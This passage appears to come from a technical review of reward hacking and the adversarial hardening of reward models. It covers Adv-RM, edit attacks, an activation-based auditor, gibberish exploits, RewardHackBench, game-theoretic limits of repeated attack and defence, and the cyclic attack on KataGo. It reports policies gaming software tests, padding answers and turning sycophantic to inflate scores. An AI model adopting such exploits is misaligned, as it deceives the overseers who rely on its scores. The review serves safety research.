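$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x)\\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives to the starting policy's responses to x. The constant C ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

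Without the threshold, the attacker could earn a high reward by writing text that both models score low. Scores of −3 and −4, for example, would earn 37 points at $\lambda$ = 10 without exploiting either model. Removing the threshold lowered the attack's success rate under the stricter definition from 93% to zero. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 instead lowered it to 16%, because the two models can give different scores to a response that both rate highly.

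No person labels the new pairs. Instead, the method assumes that a response is bad if $r_2$ scores it far lower than $r_1$ does. The researchers checked this assumption against a gold reward model. The gap between the two models' scores had almost no correlation with gold reward among ordinary responses (−0.05), while the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses. A very large gap is a reasonable sign of poor quality, but a small gap is almost uninformative. The weak signal from small gaps is a reason to doubt ensemble rules that penalise every disagreement.

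### How often the attack succeeded

The earlier success rates of 99% for the attack and 8% for plain overoptimisation come from a synthetic setting in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. Plain overoptimisation had a lower rate partly because it often produced decent answers with only minor quirks, such as too much formatting, which gave the gold model less to penalise.

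The researchers also attacked three leading reward models. Four people judged about 50 outputs per method without knowing which method had produced each one. Two language models judged a larger set.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Plain overoptimisation, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
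| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The paper's headline success rate of over 80% is roughly right when people judge whether the attacks succeeded. But for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the rate ranges from 24% to 83% depending on the judge. The researchers suspect that the attacks also fooled the language-model judges. If so, studies that rely on such judges will tend to underreport exploitation.

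One target reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other.

### What retraining gained

The researchers then trained policies against 8-billion-parameter reward models that had been trained with and without the extra pairs. The extra pairs mainly delayed overoptimisation, as ensembles do. Policies could train for up to three times as many steps before it set in, but the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. Accuracy on RewardBench went from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the extra pairs did not make the reward models worse at judging ordinary responses.

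Two rounds of attack and retraining brought the total to 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for a conventional run, because each round trains a new attacking policy. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers think the reward model overfits to the attacks, which resemble one another.

After two rounds, the attack stopped working. This was an adaptive test, since the researchers trained a new attacker against each hardened model, with DeepSeek-R1 judging the outputs. But every attacker had the same design. Each began as the same 8-billion-parameter language model, wrote more or less readable text, and maximised the same objective. When such a search fails, either the errors have gone or they lie where this kind of attacker does not look. (Two rounds is also a short contest; researchers working on the game of Go have run nine.)

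One class of errors lies outside the search by construction. Write each model's score as true quality $q$, plus a shared error $c$, plus an individual error $u_i$. The attacker's objective is then

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 = -(\lambda-1)(q+c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

The attacker's reward is the target model's score minus $\lambda$ times the second model's score. At $\lambda$ = 10, each point of error that the two models share therefore lowers the reward by nine points, as does each point of true quality. Suppose two bad responses each have a true quality of −2. If the target scores the first one 1 and the second model scores it −2, the attacker's reward is 21. If both models score the other one 1, the reward is −9. The attacker therefore learns to avoid responses that both models overrate, which an ensemble would also fail to catch. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss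 responses that all the reward models overrate. In the synthetic setting, the two models differed only in the random order of their training data, so they probably shared much of their error.

### Training against several kinds of edit

A different approach is to edit existing responses. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied reward models alongside the models that search engines use to rank passages. Both kinds of model give a text a single score, so failure can be defined the same way for both, as scoring a worse text above a better one.

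They tested four kinds of attack on reward models with 3 billion parameters. Three edit a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one, using simple changes to characters and words, token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, or plausible swaps suggested by a language model. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score goes up. In training, they penalised the reward model whenever an edited text scored higher than the original, and also tried small perturbations to each token's numerical representation. The table gives attack success rates, with the average number of edits in brackets (a failed attack counts as 512 edits).

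| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67% (256) | 88% (176) | 96% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) | 2.04% |
| Numerical perturbations | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% |
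| All four | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% |

Training works best against the attack it uses. None of the models was trained on language-model swaps, and the success rate of that attack hardly changed. Even the model with all four kinds of training failed against it 97% of the time, though the attacker needed more edits. Stronger training widened the difference between attacks used in training and those left out. The strongest training on simple edits reduced their success rate to 30%, but language-model swaps still succeeded 95% of the time.

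These attacks were adaptive in that each search started over against each defended model. The labels came from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Tamber and colleagues assumed that a rejected response stays worse than the preferred one no matter how many words the attacker changes. That assumption is probably safe after dozens of swaps.

They also showed how much measured robustness depends on the attacker's search budget. In an initial test, attacks on a search-engine model trained against simple edits succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the undefended version. Most of that apparent robustness came from stopping the attack early, because a search with up to 16 times as many candidates raised the success rates to 78% and nearly 100%, respectively.

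Larger models and more training data did not solve the problem either. Three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 were trained on 26 million comparisons. The 1-billion-parameter version failed against simple edits 86% of the time, the 3-billion version 57% and the 8-billion version 84%.

The researchers then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies of the same size. Some of the reward models had been defended with combined training at medium or high strength. Policies trained against these drifted less from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence per token, and drifted least at high strength. Gemini 3 Flash compared the finished policies on 1,774 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. With the weaker KL penalty, it preferred the high-strength policy on 46.5% of prompts and the undefended policy on 42.5%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. Medium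 and high strength did not differ significantly.

These advantages are real but small. Part of the medium-strength policy's advantage may come from its reward model being more accurate on ordinary comparisons (67.8%, against 66.9% for the undefended model). The high-strength reward model was hardly more accurate than the undefended one, at 67.1%, so robustness probably contributed too. The evidence for less reward hacking is indirect, because lower drift and a better final policy don't show whether quality would have collapsed later in training.

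### An auditor inside the reward model

Both of these methods add the attacks to the reward model's training data. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the reward model frozen and trained a separate detector. Their *hacker* is a policy, and their *auditor* is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine.

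In the first stage, the hacker earns the reward model's score plus a multiple of $\log A$, minus a KL penalty, so it gains by finding high-scoring responses that the auditor does not flag. The auditor trains on preferred responses from the human data as genuine examples and on selected hacker outputs as exploits. Both keep training, and a store of old hacker outputs stops the auditor from forgetting earlier exploits. In the second stage the auditor is frozen too, and a fresh policy trains on the reward

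$$r(x,y)\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring those values leaves 79% of the reward for a typical genuine response and 4% for a typical exploit.

The experiments covered three kinds of exploit: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing too much, and passing visible software tests without solving the problem. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

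| Training method | Sycophancy | Average length, tokens | Gaming of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Undefended reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Frozen auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM did only slightly better than an ensemble on sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues attribute its weakness to biases that both its reward models had learned from the same data, which fits the algebra above. The auditor did best on all three measures without losing much helpfulness, but the policy trained with it still gamed the tests almost five times as often as it had at the start.

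The comparison with retraining is the most informative because both methods used the hacker's outputs. The auditor may have done better because the activations contain information that the final score discards. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones and exploits had nearly identical rewards but quite different activations. This explanation is likelier than the one Beigi and colleagues give, which is that retraining is a one-time fix whereas the auditor works throughout training. Their explanation is weak because the auditor is also frozen during that training, and multiplying one frozen score by another gives a single fixed evaluator.

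Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, also found retraining insufficient. During policy training, a language model listed bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as opening most counselling replies with "Okay". The researchers retrained the reward model on those behaviours and trained a policy against the new version, which is a mild adaptive test. The policy still hacked the new version by their criterion, which is that an external benchmark score falls while the reward keeps rising.

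Exploits and defences both transferred between tasks in Beigi and colleagues' experiments. A hacker trained only to game software tests also became more sycophantic, going from 36.2% to 58.7%. One trained on sycophancy gamed tests 28.3% of the time, up from 4.2%. Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and length, but less well to coding. An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced the average response from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as short as the 162 achieved by an auditor specialised in length. It reduced the gaming of tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an auditor specialised in coding reached 19.6%. The chance that an auditor ranked a random genuine response above a random exploit was about 76% when transferring between sycophancy and length, and between 55% and 62% when one of the two tasks was coding, compared with 50% for guessing.

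The auditor's accuracy on its own task is less clear. The researchers report that it misclassified 4–9% of responses and that it ranked a genuine response above an exploit 79–84% of the time. These results cannot come from the same test set, because error rates that low imply a ranking accuracy of at least 85%. In the test with the 4–9% error rates, the genuine responses came from the same pool as the auditor's training examples, which may have made that test easier.

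The auditor faced an adaptive attacker, the hacker, only during the auditor's training. Afterwards it faced an ordinary policy with a KL penalty, which the researchers argue is a milder threat. They did not train a new hacker against the finished auditor, so the number of exploits it would still miss is unknown. The researchers used task measures to decide what counted as bad: an existing sycophancy test, response length together with overlap with reference summaries, and GPT-4's classification of the code.

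A formula chose the exploits used to train the auditor. It picked hacker outputs that scored higher than the human-preferred response and whose activations did not point from the rejected response towards the preferred one. If the human data favour long answers, padding moves the activations in that direction, so the formula is unlikely to select padded answers as exploits. Beigi and colleagues say their method may not fix faults in the preference data.

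### High scores for meaningless text

Adv-RM's attackers wrote language that people could at least partly read. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. It applied a fixed transformation that turned the attacking policy's output into meaningless text before the reward model scored it, and used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that scored highly.

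The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average of 17.5 points. Outputs from one version of the attack averaged 33.6 points, and 97.6% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Outputs from the other version averaged 43.8, and all of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer. On a second Skywork model, built on Qwen, the two versions outscored GPT-5 97.9% and 92.9% of the time.

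The reward model gives nearly all gibberish low scores, but an optimiser can still find the exceptions. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 on the main target, and none beat GPT-5. Before training, the second attack succeeded about 1% of the time. The score can also depend on the whole text. In the first attack, outputs cut to 1,792 tokens scored about 7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30, so a defence that tests short samples would have missed them.

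No one had to judge these outputs because they are obviously meaningless. The targets had no adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy but did not test. They also used no KL penalty. An ordinary policy starts from readable text and would rarely produce such outputs, so the result shows that large errors exist, but not that normal training would reach them. It also means that the failure of Adv-RM's attacker to find errors does not establish that none exist, because that attacker never searched this region.

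Policies can exploit reward models just as thoroughly with readable text. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on competition mathematics against process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The policies earned rewards above 0.9 out of 1 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. The researchers traced 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts. These reward models also had no special defence, but the correct answers are known, so the outputs were clearly bad.

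### Small faults in plausible answers

Reward models also fail on text that looks normal. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. The flaws fall into 13 types, including invented authority, missing reasoning steps, and the removal of necessary caveats. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the good answers, GPT-5-mini inserted one flaw into each, and three law students checked the results. The flawed versions are only 1% longer on average, so a preference for length can't explain the failures. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

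Eight open reward models scored the good answer above the flawed one between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time on average, but results were much worse for particular flaws. One 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time when the flawed one had lost its caveats. Training a policy against that model would strongly reward it for sounding certain. Larger models did not always do better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, below one with 3 billion.

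Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A reward model's last step multiplies the response's final activations h by a fixed list of weights w, so the score is $w \cdot h$. For each of the three or four flaws that a model handles worst, they take the pairs that fooled it and average the change in h from the good answer to the flawed one. This gives a direction v that the model wrongly rewards. They then subtract from w a multiple $\alpha$ of the part that lies along these directions. For any such direction, the new weights $w'$ satisfy

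$$w' \cdot v = (1-\alpha)\, w \cdot v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, moving along v no longer changes the score. The edited models use values between 1.1 and 2.5, so they penalise what they used to reward. This could also penalise good answers that share the feature.

The edit raised the rate of correct preferences on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while fine-tuning on the same examples raised it by about seven. On the other flaws, five models improved and three got slightly worse. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RM-Bench, rose for seven of the eight models, but the researchers had used RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, so this was not an independent check.

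The edited models were tested only on fixed pairs. Nobody trained an attacker against them or used them to train a policy. The edit changes the score along three or four directions, but even the smallest model's activations have about a thousand dimensions, so a policy might still find exploits in the rest.

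## Whether repeated attack and defence reaches a stable end

Adv-RM stopped after two rounds, when a newly trained attacker could no longer fool the reward model. With more rounds, the reward model might end up with no errors left to exploit. The two sides might also keep repeating earlier attacks and defences, or reach a point where neither can improve but the attacker still sometimes succeeds.

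### The contest as a game

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is the other's loss. In the simplest case, a defender picks a classifier h, an attacker picks a rule φ for altering inputs, and the attacker's payoff is the resulting error rate.

- A *best response* is the choice that does best against a given choice by the other side.
- A *pure equilibrium* is a pair (h, φ) in which each is a best response to the other, so neither side gains by changing alone.
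- In a *mixed equilibrium*, the two sides choose at random with fixed probabilities, and neither gains by changing its own probabilities.
- The *value* of the game is the average payoff at equilibrium.

Repeated adversarial training is roughly a sequence of best responses by the classifier and the attacker. It can settle on one classifier and one attack only if they form a pure equilibrium, and such an equilibrium may not exist.

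*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, repeated attack and defence does not reach a stable end. It considers two classes of input, both of which can occur anywhere, even if only rarely. The attacker may move each input by at most ε and incurs a small penalty for doing so. The following argument is for the case where the penalty is a fixed amount per input moved.

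1. The attacker moves only inputs that the classifier gets right and that lie close enough to the boundary to cross it. Moving any other input costs something and gains nothing.
2. Consider the strip just inside the region that the classifier labels positive. Its positive inputs have all left. The remaining inputs are negative ones that the classifier already had wrong, or that the attacker has just moved in.
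3. The defender's best response is therefore to relabel the strip as negative.
4. The boundary has now moved, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

If the attacker faces no penalty for moving inputs, a stable pair of attack and defence can exist, but only in a trivial sense. With two overlapping bell curves, the attacker can push every input towards the boundary, including those that can't reach it, and the best boundary stays where it was.

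Adversarial training therefore never finishes in this setting, because each classifier it produces has a new optimal attack. The theorem doesn't establish how many errors the new attack causes, so the error rate could still fall to a tolerable level.

The defender can do better by choosing at random between two classifiers. Pinot and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, occasionally using a second one that is the best response to the best attack on the first gives a strictly better worst case than using the first alone. An attack that succeeds against one tends to fail against the other. In their toy example, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier, seven after adversarial training, and 6.5 on average against an even mixture.

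They also tried this on CIFAR-10, using an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network the rest of the time. Accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 83% to 80%.

### When both sides randomise

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium once the attacker randomises too. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that it does, at least approximately. Let μ be a probability distribution over classifiers, and let Q be any altered version of the data that the attacker can produce by moving each input at most ε, possibly at random. With ℓ for the loss, which here just counts errors,

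$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h,x,y)\big] \;=\; \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h,x,y)\big]$$

On the left, the defender commits first and the attacker responds. On the right, the order is reversed. Moving second is normally an advantage, and the size of that advantage, called the *duality gap*, is zero here. The result requires a bounded loss and a continuity condition, which error counts satisfy for ordinary neural networks. The defender can then get arbitrarily close to equilibrium, and can reach it exactly under some further conditions.

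In an example from their paper, half of all inputs sit at 0 and are negative. The other half are positive, split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has only two classifiers. Classifier A labels an input positive if it lies below −½, and classifier B labels it positive if it lies above +½.

The attacker always moves the positive inputs to 0, where both classifiers classify them as negative. That alone gives an error rate of one half. The attacker then only has to decide where to move the negative inputs.

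| | Attacker sends negatives to −1 | Attacker sends negatives to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses A | 100% errors | 50% errors |
| Defender uses B | 50% errors | 100% errors |

Alternating best responses never settle here. If the defender uses A, the attacker moves the negatives to −1. The defender then switches to B, the attacker moves them to +1, and the defender returns to A, which restarts the cycle. The error rate alternates between 50% and 100%.

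If the defender uses A with probability p, the error rate is (1 + p)/2 when the attacker moves the negatives to −1 and 1 − p/2 when it moves them to +1. The defender minimises the higher of these two rates by choosing p = ½, which makes both 75%. The attacker likewise does best by choosing −1 or +1 with equal probability for each negative input. Neither side can then improve by changing its own strategy, so this is a mixed equilibrium, but three quarters of the inputs are still misclassified.

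The value of a game measures residual exploitability. It is the lowest error rate that the defender can guarantee against the best attack, and it need not be zero. It depends on which classifiers are available. A classifier that labels every input negative is wrong on only half of them, whatever the attacker does. No classifier can guarantee a lower error rate, because the attacker can put every input at 0 and make the classes indistinguishable. Without an attacker, a classifier that labels only the inputs near 0 negative would make no errors, so the attacker causes the entire 50% error rate.

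Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be hard to find. Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly attacks the current mixture of classifiers and shifts probability towards those that withstand the attacks best. With L classifiers, its error after T steps shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{L/T}$, but only if each attack is nearly optimal, and finding an optimal attack is usually NP-hard. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, mixtures of networks beat ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point. Training two networks took about four times as long as the ordinary method, and training four took twelve times as long.

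That gain is far smaller than the 13 points that Pinot and colleagues reported. The two set-ups differ, but the larger figure may partly reflect a weak attack. An attack that follows the average gradient of two classifiers can produce an input that fools neither.

### A randomly drawn reward model is still one function

Randomising helps a classifier because a mixture of classifiers can be right half the time on the same input, which a single classifier can't. A reward model can already return any number, so it has less to gain from randomising.

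Suppose a developer draws a reward model at random for each response, choosing $r_i$ with probability $p_i$, and the policy can't tell which one it will face. Its expected reward is

$$\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

Drawing a reward model at random from the group gives the same expected reward as using the group's weighted mean as a single fixed evaluator. A KL penalty doesn't depend on which model is drawn, so the optimal policy is the same in both cases. Random drawing only makes the training signal noisier. For example, suppose two reward models are drawn equally often. One gives a padded answer 3 points and the other gives it 0, while both give a sound answer 1. Padding scores 1.5 on average, so the policy learns to pad even though half the draws penalise it.

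Best-of-n is an exception when the reward model is drawn at random before the answer is selected. In the same example, the padded answer would score highest under the first reward model and the sound answer under the second, so half the winners would be padded. Selecting by the mean score would choose the padded answer every time. With other scores, the random draw could just as easily do worse than the mean.

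The same algebra applies to reward models if the attacker's payoff is the undeserved score, meaning the rise in proxy reward since the start of training minus the rise in true reward. This payoff is linear in the reward model, so at equilibrium a developer who can average reward models doesn't need to draw them at random. Meunier and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers, that the duality gap is zero without randomising if the loss and the set of classifiers are both convex.

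The value of this game can't be negative, because the attacker can always leave the policy unchanged. It is zero only if the developer can find a reward model, or an average of several, whose error no reachable policy can exploit. Suppose every available reward model overrates lists by one point and makes no other mistake. Then an attacker who can turn a policy that never writes lists into one that always does will gain one undeserved point at equilibrium, no matter how many rounds came before.

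### The cyclic attack on KataGo

None of this shows how large the value is for real networks, or whether training gets near it. The most complete test of repeated hardening comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is an open-source Go program that normally plays far better than any person. Its neural network proposes moves and evaluates positions, and a search examines positions that could follow. Researchers measure the search in *visits* per move, roughly the number of positions it examines. One recent version becomes stronger than the best human players at about 64 visits per move.

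*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to attack a frozen copy of KataGo. It wins with a *cyclic attack*, shown in sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring, most simply by capturing the small group inside it, but it keeps rating its position as winning until long after the ring is lost. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million, but it loses to human amateurs.

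Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024; published at AAAI 2025). The table gives the main results. Every attacker used 600 visits per move. The last column counts all the compute used to train each program, including the earlier versions it was trained from. For comparison, a copy of the defender would win half its games against the defender, with 100% of the defender's training compute.

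| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute, share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, to December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Example positions, to May 2024 | Another cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
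| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |
| Different network design | Fine-tuned original | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Training on known positions

KataGo's developer began the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made cyclic positions. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that attacker against the defended program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The fine-tuning took 8% of the compute used for the defence. They don't state a search setting for the 92%, so the table's figures of 65% and 27% are more informative.

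They also found a new kind of weakness. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attack works poorly when KataGo searches more deeply.

In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks. By May the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0%. The researchers then trained another cyclic attacker, which did better against the new version than the previous cyclic attacker had done against the old version, so testing only the old attacks would have missed the remaining weakness. The new attacker's extra training took 293 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for all the training of the program it attacked.

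### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the researchers trained the defender and the attacker in turn. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the new defender.

Unlike the two-classifier example, the contest didn't go round in circles. The defender's training data included games from every earlier round, and with at least 16 visits each defender could usually beat the latest attacker and all the previous ones. The attackers could also still beat earlier defenders. Yet all nine attacks were cyclic, differing in the size, shape and position of the stones inside the ring. A person who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop them all, but the network seems to have learned to stop each one more or less separately.

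At the end, the ninth attacker won 42% of games against a defender using 65,536 visits, over a hundred times as many as the attacker used. The researchers also trained a fresh attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and gave it no access to the intermediate defenders. It still found a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

The defence seemed to be working in rounds five, six and eight, when the attackers did badly against the defenders they had trained on. But the ninth attacker beat those same defenders even at high levels of search, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck. A researcher who stopped after round five could easily have announced that the program was robust. So I put limited weight on Adv-RM's attacker failing after two rounds.

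Attackers did win less often against the defended KataGo at high search. At 4,096 visits, the original attack won 97% of games against undefended KataGo, while the ninth attacker won 59% against the final defender. The fresh attacker's progress stalled at a 4% win rate, and a second one, which won 91% of games at 512 visits, won only 5% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account, likewise reports that new attacks need more compute than attacks on undefended KataGo. These results don't show that the final defender is safe from low-compute attacks at high search, because attack training is hard to predict. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked.

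There was no such gain at low search. After 500 GPU-days of training, the fresh attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, and it took less training than the original attacker had needed to beat undefended KataGo. Hardening also made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go. The undefended version won 66% of games between the two at 4,096 visits, though both remained far stronger than any person.

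An attacker's compute was 26% of the defender's total, but that total includes the original training of KataGo. Within the nine rounds, the attackers used far more than the defenders, 5,114 GPU-days compared with 282. Learning to stop a known attack took little compute, and nearly all of it went into finding the next one. Tseng and colleagues ran out of compute after nine rounds, so nobody knows whether a hundred would have exhausted the cyclic attacks.

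### A different network with the same weakness

KataGo's network is convolutional, which means it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. That might explain why it misjudges large rings. For the third defence, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at the level of a top professional, and the original attacker still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without any further training. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. (The attacker's compute looks large in the table only because the transformer had so little training.)

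The original attack also worked, to varying degrees, on at least five other Go programs, so this is a shared error of the kind that limits ensembles. All of them probably learned by playing against themselves. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is the cause, since a program that faces only its own style of play may never encounter a ring like this.

### Where robustness stands in 2026

Progress on Go since then has been modest. Tseng and colleagues cite a network combining convolutional and transformer layers that handled a set of cyclic positions better but was still vulnerable. No Go program appears to have withstood a newly trained attacker in a published test.

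Players still talk about the weakness. In August 2026, the Chinese outlet 三言财经 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) that the champion Ke Jie had said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by pretending to play badly. Ke made the remark without a test and gave no program version or search setting. A better-known result from July 2026 has little to do with exploits. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start and KataGo limited to 20 seconds per move. Shin won the deciding game with cautious, conventional play.

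Repeated hardening has had more success with language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a defending model alongside an attacking model that writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Three standard attack methods succeeded 45%, 49% and 62% of the time against the original model, but 7%, 10% and 25% of the time when run directly against the finished defender. The 25% came from GCG, which doesn't need to produce readable prompts, whereas the defence had concentrated on readable ones. An earlier method of joint training did slightly better against GCG, at 23%, and much worse against the other two. The attacking model that the defender had trained with succeeded 11% of the time. None of these tests involved further training of an attacking model against the finished defender, which is how the Go attackers beat every defence.

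Attacks that need less compute might allow more rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a game-playing program fails, without training an attacker. If something similar worked in Go, it would reduce the largest use of compute in the nine-round experiment.

### How far the Go results apply to reward models

In several ways, a Go program should be easier to defend than a reward model. The rules of Go determine the winner exactly and automatically, so every attack comes with a correct label, which attacks on reward models usually lack. A Go attacker also has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, while a policy can write almost any text. Go doesn't force a choice between playing well and being hard to exploit, since perfect play would achieve both. KataGo can also search for longer when a position is difficult,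 whereas most reward models score a response in a single pass. That is closer to KataGo at one visit, where all nine defenders remained easy to beat.

Other differences favour the reward model. A Go attacker doesn't have to play normally, and one in these experiments opened its games by passing several times. A KL penalty keeps a language model near sensible text, which may rule out many exploits of this kind. The Go attackers could also query the defender's network while planning each move, and they were trained only to beat it. An ordinary policy receives only scores, and much of what raises its score is real improvement. A single mistake by the reward model may also do less harm, because one overrated habit may lower a policy's quality only slightly, while one lost ring can decide a whole game of Go.

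The Go results are therefore poor evidence about how much exploitation ordinary training would produce, but much better evidence about how well a hardened evaluator withstands a determined attacker. Go's advantages make the failures against such attackers more worrying. If a network didn't learn the general idea of a ring from nine rounds of training with perfect labels, a reward model is unlikely to learn the general idea of padding from a few rounds with doubtful labels.

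All these attackers also had the advantage of training against a frozen defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest removing this advantage by updating the defender while the attacker is still learning. In Go that would change the threat model, since anyone can download a copy of KataGo and practise against it in private. But a developer training a language model controls both the policy and the reward model, and can retrain the reward model as soon as the policy starts to exploit it.

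## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

In iterated training, a developer keeps the reward model up to date by repeating four steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Ask a labeller, either a person or another model, which response in each pair is better.
3. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons.
4. Optimise the policy against the new reward model, then return to step 1.

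The new comparisons cover the kinds of response the policy now produces, on which the old reward model could only extrapolate. If the policy has started to pad its answers, the labeller can mark the padded ones down, and the new reward model stops rewarding padding. This is consistent with the inevitability theorems, which don't imply that the same exploit works on every evaluator.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that in 2022 Anthropic became the first to retrain its reward models as the policy changed. They say it did so because the reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses, for which it had little data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) also cites reports of such pipelines from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The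 companies' reports all date from 2022 and 2023, so current practice may differ.

### Why a fixed proxy fails and updates can help

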